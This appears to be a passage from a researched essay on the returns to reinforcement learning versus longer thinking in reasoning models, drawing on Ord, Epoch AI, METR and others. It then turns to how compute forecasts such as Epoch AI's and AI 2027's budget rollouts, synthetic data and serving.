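| o1, thinking time | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
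| o1, reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raises the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes 100 times as much thinking, but about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. (The exact slopes in the table give 4,300 to 7,400 times, which Ord rounds up.) If longer thinking needs k times the compute to produce some gain, reinforcement learning needs about k² times, so ten times the reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times the thinking.

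A comparison of o1 with o3 fits this rule. OpenAI reported that o3 had ten times o1's training compute, and Ord found that it matches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. The two models have nearly identical pre-training losses, so a better base model probably doesn't explain the difference. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, but this is weaker support because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, and Ord infers another tenfold increase from the pattern.

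Ord connects the poor returns to how little a model learns from each rollout. A score of right or wrong at the end of thousands of tokens provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction. But a constant reduction in information per FLOP would shift the whole line to the right without flattening it.

Rollouts that lengthen during training could better explain the flatter line. R1-Zero's responses got longer throughout its training. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, and a developer could recover some of the loss by keeping rollouts short.

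### Better answers and longer answers

Ord had already tried to separate the two sources of improvement in a single model. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. Anthropic's recent disclosures support this assumption by showing that the two models have about the same pre-training loss.

Ord drew a trend line through the reasoning model's scores at several lengths of thinking and read off the predicted score at the length the older model used. The gap between that score and the older model's actual score is the improvement at equal length, and the rest of the reasoning model's improvement comes from thinking longer.

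| | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Longer thinking's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the reasoning model used up to 30 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had looked at the same data and credited about half of the improvement to training and half to longer thinking. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking switched off. Ord replied that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still wrote answers about twice as long in that mode, so the comparison wasn't at equal length.

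We can't tell from the percentages whether training or inference compute caused the gain. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so longer thinking would have achieved little without reinforcement learning. Ord accepts this, and suggests that reinforcement learning's most important legacy may be making long reasoning useful. His point is about who bears the cost, since reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the cost of training these first models, while using them at their best multiplied the cost of each answer by 30.

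The split also comes from a model with very little reinforcement learning. o3 needs a third of the tokens, which is equivalent to about half a tenfold increase in thinking on a log scale, or about 15 points in the middle of the AIME range. That is well above the 4 to 9 points in the table, although the tests and models differ. The first generation's improvement at equal thinking length may have been unusually small.

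### When more reinforcement learning stops being cheap

Despite its shallow slope, reinforcement learning has improved models with little added compute because companies started with so little of it. In Ord's example, reinforcement learning initially uses 1% as much compute as pre-training. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training amount, an increase of under 10%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training amount, a 5.5-fold increase.

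xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point, in a chart with equal-looking bars for the two stages. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability, and then the end of cheap growth. Epoch AI is less sure about Grok 4 and assumes that its reinforcement learning took between 10 and 100% as much compute as pre-training. At the lower end, the next tenfold increase would raise the total by only 1.8 times.

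Ord then estimates what it would take to repeat the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which used to require about 100 times the pre-training compute. Two earlier studies suggest that using about 1,000 times the inference compute gives the same gain. Ord squares that figure to get a millionfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. For a model like Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, this would mean replacing every chip with five data centres of the same size.

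This last estimate is fragile because one of the two earlier studies was about board games, and squaring magnifies any error. If 100 times the pre-training were equivalent to 100 times the inference, the estimate would fall from a million to 10,000.

Ord's smaller ratio is more useful, because it leads to a rule for when a developer should train more. Suppose reinforcement learning has cost R so far, and serving the model over its lifetime will cost S. Ten times the reinforcement learning costs an extra 9R. Getting the same improvement by tripling the length of every answer costs an extra 2S. Training is the cheaper choice as long as:

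9R < 2S, or R < 0.22S

OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on inference in 2025. If all of that had gone to a single model, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would have paid for itself as long as the existing reinforcement learning had cost less than about $1.8 billion. The true limit is lower, because the spending was spread across several models and not every customer needs long reasoning. Even so, a company with many customers has good reason to keep increasing reinforcement learning well after it stops being a minor expense.

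Ord concluded that longer thinking is the main kind of scaling left, so customers will have to pay for further gains each time they use a model. He based this partly on the view that pre-training had stalled, but METR later found that OpenAI's pre-training losses have fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as in the years before.

### Three meanings of capability

People in this debate use "capability" for three different quantities:

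| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| What a model can do at a fixed cost | Give every model the same budget per question |
| What a model can do at any cost | Allow very long reasoning or thousands of attempts |
| What users receive | Test the model at the settings and prices on offer |

The best score a model can reach with unlimited compute and the quality its users receive do not always improve together. A model that reasons well for a million tokens has a higher best score, but its customers gain nothing if the product stops it after 10,000. A small model that imitates a large one may improve what users receive without solving any problem that the large one couldn't.

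Ord attributes the improvement at fixed length to the model itself and the rest to longer thinking, which the user pays for. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, disputes the size of the first part. By Ord's account, he holds that reinforcement learning makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You of Epoch AI holds that the rise in tokens happened once, when companies introduced reasoning, and that later gains will come from further reinforcement learning.

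Ord's own figures partly support Hendrycks. If o3 needs a third of o1's tokens and GPT-5 a third of o3's, GPT-5 can match o1's results with about a ninth of the tokens, after only eight months. That is a large improvement at a fixed length of reasoning, but it doesn't refute Ord, who predicted roughly this gain for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning and doubts that companies can afford many more such increases.

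You's claim is harder to check because it is about how many tokens the best results will need in future. Longer answers to harder tasks would look like a continuation of the trend, even if the model had become no more wasteful.

### Longer tasks and heavier thinking

A model may use more compute because its tasks are larger, or because it uses more compute on tasks of the same size. In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests separating the two by dividing the cost of the model's work by what a person would charge for it.

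For example, suppose one model costs $1 to run on a task that takes a programmer an hour, and its successor costs $10 to run on a task that takes ten hours. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but the cost per hour of human work is the same. A developer could repeat that kind of progress many times without AI becoming more expensive than people. If the successor instead cost $10 to run on the one-hour task, AI would no longer be cheaper than people after a few more such steps.

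Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind. He makes an exception for results such as gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where more thinking on each problem probably mattered. The graphs in his argument use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't test it.

METR has data that could test it. The group measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, and Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of the work has grown too. In the discussion under Greenblatt's essay, he reported that the budgets at which models work best can still be rising, even per hour of human work. He also found that newer OpenAI models don't do better at every budget, and that an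 older model is cheaper for some lengths of task.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves only show how agents perform when they are cut off early. An agent that expects a large budget may leave essential parts of the job until the end, so it will do badly if stopped at a small one. Ord agreed that this was a good point. In a fair test, each agent would know its budget in advance so it could plan for it.

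### One model's reasoning as the next model's lesson

Ord assumes that the user pays for long thinking. But the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote in a January 2025 comment, which Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor.

In this process, o1 would work through a hard problem at great length until it found the answer. The developer would then remove the dead ends and train the next model on the short solution that remained. That model could solve similar problems more directly, and could solve harder ones by thinking at length itself.

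Gwern concluded that a company might prefer to keep its most expensive model for internal use and sell only small models trained on its work. Thinking that is 1,000 times too expensive for customers might be 100 times too expensive in the next generation and eventually cost nothing extra. Gwern also concluded that the developer's data centres would mostly search for solutions, since training on those solutions takes much less compute. Go programs had followed this path, and their final networks played very well with hardly any search.

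Training a model on solutions produced by long thinking could reduce total compute. Suppose a developer uses a million tokens on each of 10 million problems, or 10^13 tokens in total, and its service answers a billion questions a day at 3,000 tokens each. If training on the solutions lets a model of the same size answer equally well in 1,000 tokens, the service uses 2 × 10^12 fewer tokens a day. After five days, this reduction offsets the tokens used to generate the solutions, though not the compute used to train on them.

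Some parts of the process clearly work. DeepSeek used R1-Zero's solutions to start training R1, and a new model trained on saved rollouts can learn most of what the original model learned. But Gwern was inferring OpenAI's strategy from outside, and OpenAI hasn't published a method in which o1's solutions trained o3. In *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord points out that reinforcement learning is limited to skills with checkable rewards. Gwern's proposal has much the same limit, because it needs a way to recognise good solutions.

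Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference depend on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train their own models. If they use it in training, the compute used for long thinking counts as R&D, and its cost doesn't rise with the number of users.

### What recipes can change

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that, for tasks a model can already do, longer thinking often seems to use compute more efficiently than more reinforcement learning does. But it questions whether Ord's ratio will last, because the ratio comes from a few points on graphs without proper axes, and because OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

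Khatri and colleagues' experiments make it possible to say how much the recipe matters. They held out 1,000 mathematics problems from training and had the model attempt each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They then fitted this curve:

gain = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the success rate rises.

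The curve predicted the paper's largest runs well. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the next 50,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

From the formula, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. Ord's 10,000-fold increase corresponds to a B of about 0.3, if the success rate starts near zero and can approach 100%. Small changes in B have very large effects:

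| B | Compute needed to go from 20% to 80% of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 10,000-fold |
| 0.45 | about 470-fold |
| 0.6 | about 100-fold |
| 1.0 | 16-fold |

Doubling a recipe's exponent would therefore close the gap between reinforcement learning and longer thinking in Ord's comparison. Epoch AI reads Khatri and colleagues' charts as showing that performance rises more than twice as steeply with their best recipe as with a standard one. It adds that these runs were far smaller than o1's or o3's, so the improvement might not carry over to runs of that size.

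The recipe also affects the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found that the choice of training objective and numerical precision raised it, while problem order and score averaging mostly changed how fast the model reached it. Some methods that looked best in short runs ended up worse in long ones. The base model matters even more. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Better pre-training can thus make every later hour of rollouts more useful, an effect that Ord's separate slopes leave out.

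### How to spend a fixed number of rollouts

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, asked how a developer should divide a given budget. The total number of rollouts is the product of three choices:

rollouts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

The experiments took about 120,000 H200-hours and tested different combinations on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The base model solved the easy set of problems in 30 to 60% of its attempts and the hard set in at most about 6%.

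With a small budget, few attempts per problem worked best, and the model improved quickly before levelling off. With a larger budget, more attempts per problem gave better results than training for longer. The best number of attempts rose steadily with the budget and then levelled off. On the easy set, 512 attempts remained best even when the researchers tried 2,048. The best number stopped rising earlier on the hard set.

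A developer who keeps the number of attempts fixed and trains for longer will therefore see the curve flatten too soon, and may conclude that reinforcement learning can't deliver further gains. Ord's charts don't show whether this happened, because OpenAI didn't publish how it divided the compute. But the study partly supports Ord, because with one base model and one set of problems, adding compute eventually stopped helping even when it was divided in the best way. Cheng, Xie and colleagues compare this with pre-training, where a larger model needs more data to benefit.

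On the easy set, the extra attempts made the model more reliable at what it could already do. On the hard set, they helped it find rare solutions, which increased the number of problems it could solve at all. Greater reliability raises what a model can do with a fixed amount of compute, while learning from rare solutions can extend what it can do even with unlimited compute.

### One attempt or 1,024

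Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets models solve problems they could not otherwise solve with any amount of inference compute. Epoch AI thinks it does, and cites many of METR's long tasks as work that earlier models could not have completed however long they thought. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* by letting models try each problem up to 1,024 times. They trained two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on 48,000 mathematics problems, using about 1.6 million rollouts for each model.

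Training can increase the number of problems a model solves in one attempt while reducing the number it solves at least once in 1,024 attempts. Suppose a test has 100 problems, and the original model has a 5% chance of solving each one per attempt. It solves 5 on average with one attempt and practically all of them with 1,024. Suppose that after training, the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 80 problems and never solves the other 20. It now solves 40 on average with one attempt, but only 80 with 1,024.

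That was the most common pattern in the study, especially in mathematics. The reverse happened on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved at first. Training raised the model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts. Results on programming problems moved in either direction, depending on whether the training included code.

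Cheng, Huang and colleagues also sorted the 14-billion-parameter model's solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66, so training made the model concentrate on methods that worked. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies may not be new, because the original might have used them if given more attempts.

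These runs lasted 200 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and much longer training on varied tasks may do more to extend what models can do. Whether training adds new abilities or makes rare successes common often matters little to customers. They can use a one-in-a-thousand success only if something picks it out from the failures, so making it common can be very valuable to them.

### Faster progress since 2024

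AI progress sped up around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and longer thinking, whereas it should have slowed if both were weak substitutes for pre-training. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, and it looked at the best score at each date among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Two straight lines fitted these scores better than one, with the change in April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points per year before that date and 15 after it.

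The evidence that progress sped up is fairly good, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and only 17 models set a new record. Epoch AI didn't test a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, in October 2024.

The timing only roughly matches the rise of reasoning models. The 90% range for the date ends in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. But the method requires the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump late in the year could have made the estimated date too early.

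The individual scores do contain such a jump. Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024, which stood until OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September. In December, o1 raised the record to 142.3, so it had risen at about 18 points a year since May. It rose another 11.7 points, or about 13 a year, by the release of Gemini 3 Pro 11 months later. Introducing reasoning may therefore have given a one-time boost, as You's account would suggest, after which progress continued faster than before 2024.

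But the index can't settle the dispute with Ord, because it doesn't hold cost fixed. Its entries include o1 and o3 at high effort, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and a Claude model with 32,000 tokens of thinking, so it is closer to a record of what models can do with a generous budget than at a fixed cost. Ord has said that measures that ignore cost might not show the problem that concerns him, and that he expects appreciable slowing from 2027 onwards, a forecast that is still unresolved.

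### The falling price of a given score

Ord calls longer thinking a continuing cost. Epoch AI agrees that users pay it for each answer but argues that it falls quickly. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

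Epoch AI estimated the general trend at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It raised the estimate to about 13-fold in its September 2026 article *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

Other estimates of how fast inference prices fall vary widely with the test and the level of performance. Epoch AI's *LLM inference price trends* gives declines of 9- to 900-fold a year, but it compares prices per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens a reasoning model uses. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 and 3.2-fold on the harder AIME.

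Which rate applies determines how long Ord's burden lasts. If a new ability at first needs 100 times as much thinking, its price returns to the starting level after:

| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | Time to offset a 100-fold increase |
|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 3.9 years |
| 5-fold | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| 13-fold | 1.8 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the burden is temporary for any particular ability. The newest abilities can still be expensive when they appear, and a customer who always wants the best model may keep paying high prices. The trend could also overstate the benefit for ordinary work. Epoch AI warns that distilled models do unusually well on tests and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, and that a model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent.

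Price determines which abilities most users get. A subscriber paying $20 a month spends less than a dollar a day. At constant prices, a thousandfold increase in thinking would cost hundreds of dollars a day, which few would pay. With prices falling 13-fold a year, it would take about 2.7 years for the cost to return to what it was before the increase. Part of that decline comes from better chips and software. Another part comes from training models more, often on text written by an expensive model, so that they need fewer tokens or parameters for the same answer.

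## Epoch AI and AI 2027: forecasting with rollouts in the budget

Forecasts of AI progress often start from how much computation companies will have, so forecasters have to decide how to classify the computation used for rollouts and synthetic data. Two forecasts from 2025 handled this differently. Epoch AI tracked the growth of reasoning training and asked how long that growth could continue. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, came with a budget that divides a leading company's chips among training, data generation, experiments and serving customers.

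### The catch-up calculation

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for reasoning training initially grew about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. The estimate for reasoning training rests mainly on the tenfold increase from o1 to o3, which took OpenAI four months.

Suppose reasoning training starts at a share s of pre-training and grows tenfold every m months, while pre-training grows g-fold a year. They are equal after:

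months = log₁₀(1/s) / (1/m − log₁₀(g)/12)

Epoch AI thought o1's reasoning training was probably below a tenth of pre-training. Starting from a tenth, with m = 4 and g = 4, the formula gives 1 / (0.25 − 0.05), or five months. Other starting points and growth rates give:

| Starting share of pre-training | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 months | 5 months | 6.7 months |
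| 1% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 0.1% | 11 months | 15 months | 20 months |

After that, reasoning training can grow only as fast as the developer's total budget. A budget that grows fourfold a year grows only 1.6-fold in four months. Ending pre-training would free enough chips to double reasoning training once, which would take about five weeks at the old rate. Epoch AI therefore expected growth to slow to about fourfold a year, perhaps within a year, and thought progress in reasoning models might slow too. It added that growth could stop sooner if developers ran short of suitable problems or had to spend too much on experiments.

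The predicted date depends on the starting point, but growth is so fast that even a 50- to 100-fold error shifts it by less than a year. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026 if the best reasoning runs at the time used about as much compute as DeepSeek-R1's, which it put at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs were above 10^26 FLOP. With 10^26 as the target, the formula gives 11 months from January 2025, or December 2025. Starting from the 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that DeepSeek's published figures imply for R1-Zero moves the date to autumn 2026.

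Counting chip-hours instead of FLOP gives an earlier date for reasoning training to catch up with pre-training. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, while pre-training with 10^26 FLOP takes about 110 million at 25% utilisation. At the same growth rates, reasoning training would have caught up in spring 2026. This date is more useful for a developer with a limited number of chips. OpenAI was probably ahead of DeepSeek, which would make all these dates earlier.

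The tenfold rate can't have lasted until now. If o3's reasoning training took only 10^24 FLOP, five more tenfold increases, one every four months from o3's release in April 2025, would have brought OpenAI to 10^29 FLOP by December 2026. Four million H100s at 30% utilisation would need more than two and a half years to do that much computation.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to how little compute it took to add post-training.

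In Epoch AI's example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling the post-training would cost another $4 million and help at least as much as tripling the pre-training, which would cost another $400 million. The new methods also let the developer cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance, which reduces the total to $22 million. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate because it comes from limited data and varies between tests.

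OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments, since a larger model takes longer to run in each training environment. It may also have lacked enough good training problems. Anthropic's models were better at programming than OpenAI's, so a delay would have hurt OpenAI.

A much larger run would also have taken too many chips from other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of them for three months, which You calls "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed them for customers and experiments.

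GPT-5 shows a weakness in the catch-up calculation, which assumes that pre-training keeps growing. If a developer cuts pre-training compute tenfold, reasoning training that used a tenth as much compute catches up without growing. Reasoning training can therefore match pre-training before a developer runs out of chips. OpenAI's compute for final training runs probably fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but The Information reported projections that the company's spending on R&D compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

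In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that post-training could keep up its pace for little more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. The evidence since then is indirect and mixed. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since February 2026. A return to larger pre-training runs could explain this, but so could better data or algorithms. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP counts against the prediction, and he credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent gains. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

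### AI 2027's budget

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, gives data generation its own line. The forecast covers a hypothetical leading company, modelled on OpenAI. The table shows each activity's share of the company's compute, with Dean's training line divided into its two stages:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 24% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 1% |
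| Post-training | 16% | 20% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". The 2027 shares also depend on the scenario's plot, in which the company holds back its best models and uses them for research.

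Dean guesses that OpenAI used an average of 50,000 H100s to generate training data in 2024. In Dean's example of how OpenAI might have used them, GPT-4o processes 500 trillion tokens, and OpenAI keeps about one in 16 after searching and grading. A larger model called Orion adds 5 trillion, all of which are kept. The resulting 35 trillion tokens go into post-training, perhaps for o1 and o3. By the same estimate, OpenAI processed about 800 trillion tokens for customers that year. No public figure is available to check the guess against. The 10 trillion synthetic tokens used for K2-Horizon, two years later, are a fiftieth of what GPT-4o processes in Dean's example.

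Generating many answers, grading them and training on the best is close to what happens in reinforcement learning, so some compute could be counted as either synthetic data or post-training. If rollouts take 66 to 91% of post-training time, as in the academic measurements, they use 16 to 22% of the company's compute in 2026. Adding synthetic data, AI researchers, monitoring and customers brings the share used to run models to 70–76%, though serving customers takes only 28% of the company's compute.

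### The forecast against events

Dean counts computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide it. Some of the forecast can now be compared with later estimates:

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's average compute, 2025 | 1 million H100 equivalents | about 0.9 million (OpenAI) |
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million | 16 million in operation, 20 million sold |
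| Share serving customers, 2025 | 30% | about half (OpenAI), 40% (Anthropic) |
| Share serving customers, 2026 | 28% | under a third (Anthropic, first half) |
| Largest training run, early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) |

The fleet forecast was good. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and the 0.9 million figure assumes steady growth between the two. If OpenAI quadruples its compute again in 2026, its fleet will average about 3.8 million that year, compared with Dean's forecast of 4 million.

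Dean's forecast that the serving share would fall slowly was wrong for OpenAI and about right for Anthropic. OpenAI's share rose from about a quarter in 2024 to half in 2025. Anthropic's was 40% in 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, which is consistent with the 27% implied by its reported 85% margin.

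The forecast for individual training runs was far too high. Dean assumed that 40% of the company's compute would go to training runs and that one model would get that whole share for about eight months. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that final runs took only about 7% of its 2024 compute, spread over several models. Replacing 40% with 7% in Dean's calculation gives 7 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. Companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but a gap this wide probably comes mainly from the assumed allocation.

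Even the 2024 runs that Dean describes don't add up to the 40%. Pre-training on 100,000 H100s for four months and reinforcement learning on the same number for two and a half months would take about 22% of that year's chip time. The rest of the 40% would have to include failed or unreleased runs, which Epoch AI counts as experiments. This difference in counting may explain why Dean gives experiments only 4%, while Epoch AI assigns about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute to R&D other than final runs.

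In *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many such runs one site could complete in a month, and expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A company can use that capacity to train one very large model, run many experiments or generate a lot of text, so its total capacity is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

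Anthropic has also published some data on the compute used for AI-driven research. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week at Anthropic, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of R&D compute and safety work took 6%. Dean's shares for 2026 are about 6% and 1% of R&D compute. However, Anthropic's 12% may include experiments that AI agents launched, while Dean counts only the compute for running the agents.

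### Three assumptions about the fleet

A forecast of reasoning training also depends on whether a company can move chips between customers and rollouts. Consider a developer with 100 units of compute, of which 50 serve customers, 10 generate rollouts and 40 do other R&D. Over the next year, its fleet quadruples. Three assumptions about how it uses the new chips give these results:

| | Customers | Rollouts | Other R&D | Growth in rollouts |
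|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fleets | 200 | 40 | 160 | 4-fold |
| Idle serving machines generate rollouts | 164 | 76 | 160 | 7.6-fold |
| Customers crowd out R&D | 283 | 23 | 94 | 2.3-fold |

If a forecaster assumes separate fleets, each activity keeps its share of compute, and rollouts grow as fast as everything else. This is the simplest assumption, and it suits chips that a developer doesn't control. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on machines that OpenAI can't switch to rollouts at night. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including these machines would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and at most 50%.

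If serving machines can switch to rollouts, the developer can use their idle hours. The table assumes that 18% of fleet time is idle, as it was for DeepSeek's service on one day in 2025. Using those hours nearly doubles the rollouts, but only once, because in later years the idle hours grow with the serving fleet and rollouts return to fourfold growth. Judging by the academic timings, the extra 36 units of rollouts would also need roughly 4 to 19 units for weight updates, and the network would have to deliver new weights fast enough.

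Customers crowd out rollouts if their demand grows faster than the fleet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply three- to fourfold. But chips and software are also improving. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work. At that rate, a tenfold rise in demand would require 5.7 times as much serving compute, leaving 117 of the developer's 400 units for R&D.

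Crowding out can't continue at that rate. After a second year, the fleet would have 1,600 units and customers would need nearly all of them. The developer would have to raise prices or limit use well before then. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% since the start of the year.

OpenAI's accounts fit the idea that inference mildly crowds out R&D. From 2024 to 2025, its spending on inference rose more than fourfold, while its spending on R&D compute less than doubled. Anthropic's recent growth doesn't fit as well, because most of its compute still went to R&D in early 2026 while its revenue was rising very quickly. Serving customers uses chips, but their payments also help a company rent more. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You compares that rate with threefold a year at OpenAI. A forecaster who assumes a fixed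 number of chips will therefore overestimate how much serving customers reduces R&D compute, at least while there are more chips to rent.

### How much of the world's compute is left to rent

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the rest of the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Epoch AI estimates that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) held under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, which is 38% of the world total if new chips take three months to enter service and 51% if they take six, so whether they held under half depends on how quickly data centres install new chips.

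Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, open models, and software for images, biology or robotics. Developers can also rent compute from each other. Anthropic agreed to take over xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Such a deal can greatly change one company's forecast without changing the five companies' total.

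In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute. Their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, so their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of new chip sales, their share would reach 80% in about three years.

After that, a developer could grow only about as fast as chip production. To sustain fourfold growth, companies would have to more than double their spending on data centres and chips every year, from a total that Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion in 2026. The split between customers and research would then matter more, because R&D compute could grow faster than the world's chip supply only by diverting chips from customers. A developer that uses half its compute to serve customers could double its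 R&D compute this way only once, and would lose its revenue.

### When a forecast needs the split

A trend in total R&D compute avoids most of these problems. Rollouts, synthetic data and failed experiments all count as R&D, so it doesn't matter how a company divides them. The trend would also have held for GPT-5, because total R&D compute rose even though the final training run shrank. But the forecaster still has to separate R&D from serving, and a trend in dollars has to allow for changing chip prices. The total would also leave out customers' sessions that a company later trains on, as Cursor does.

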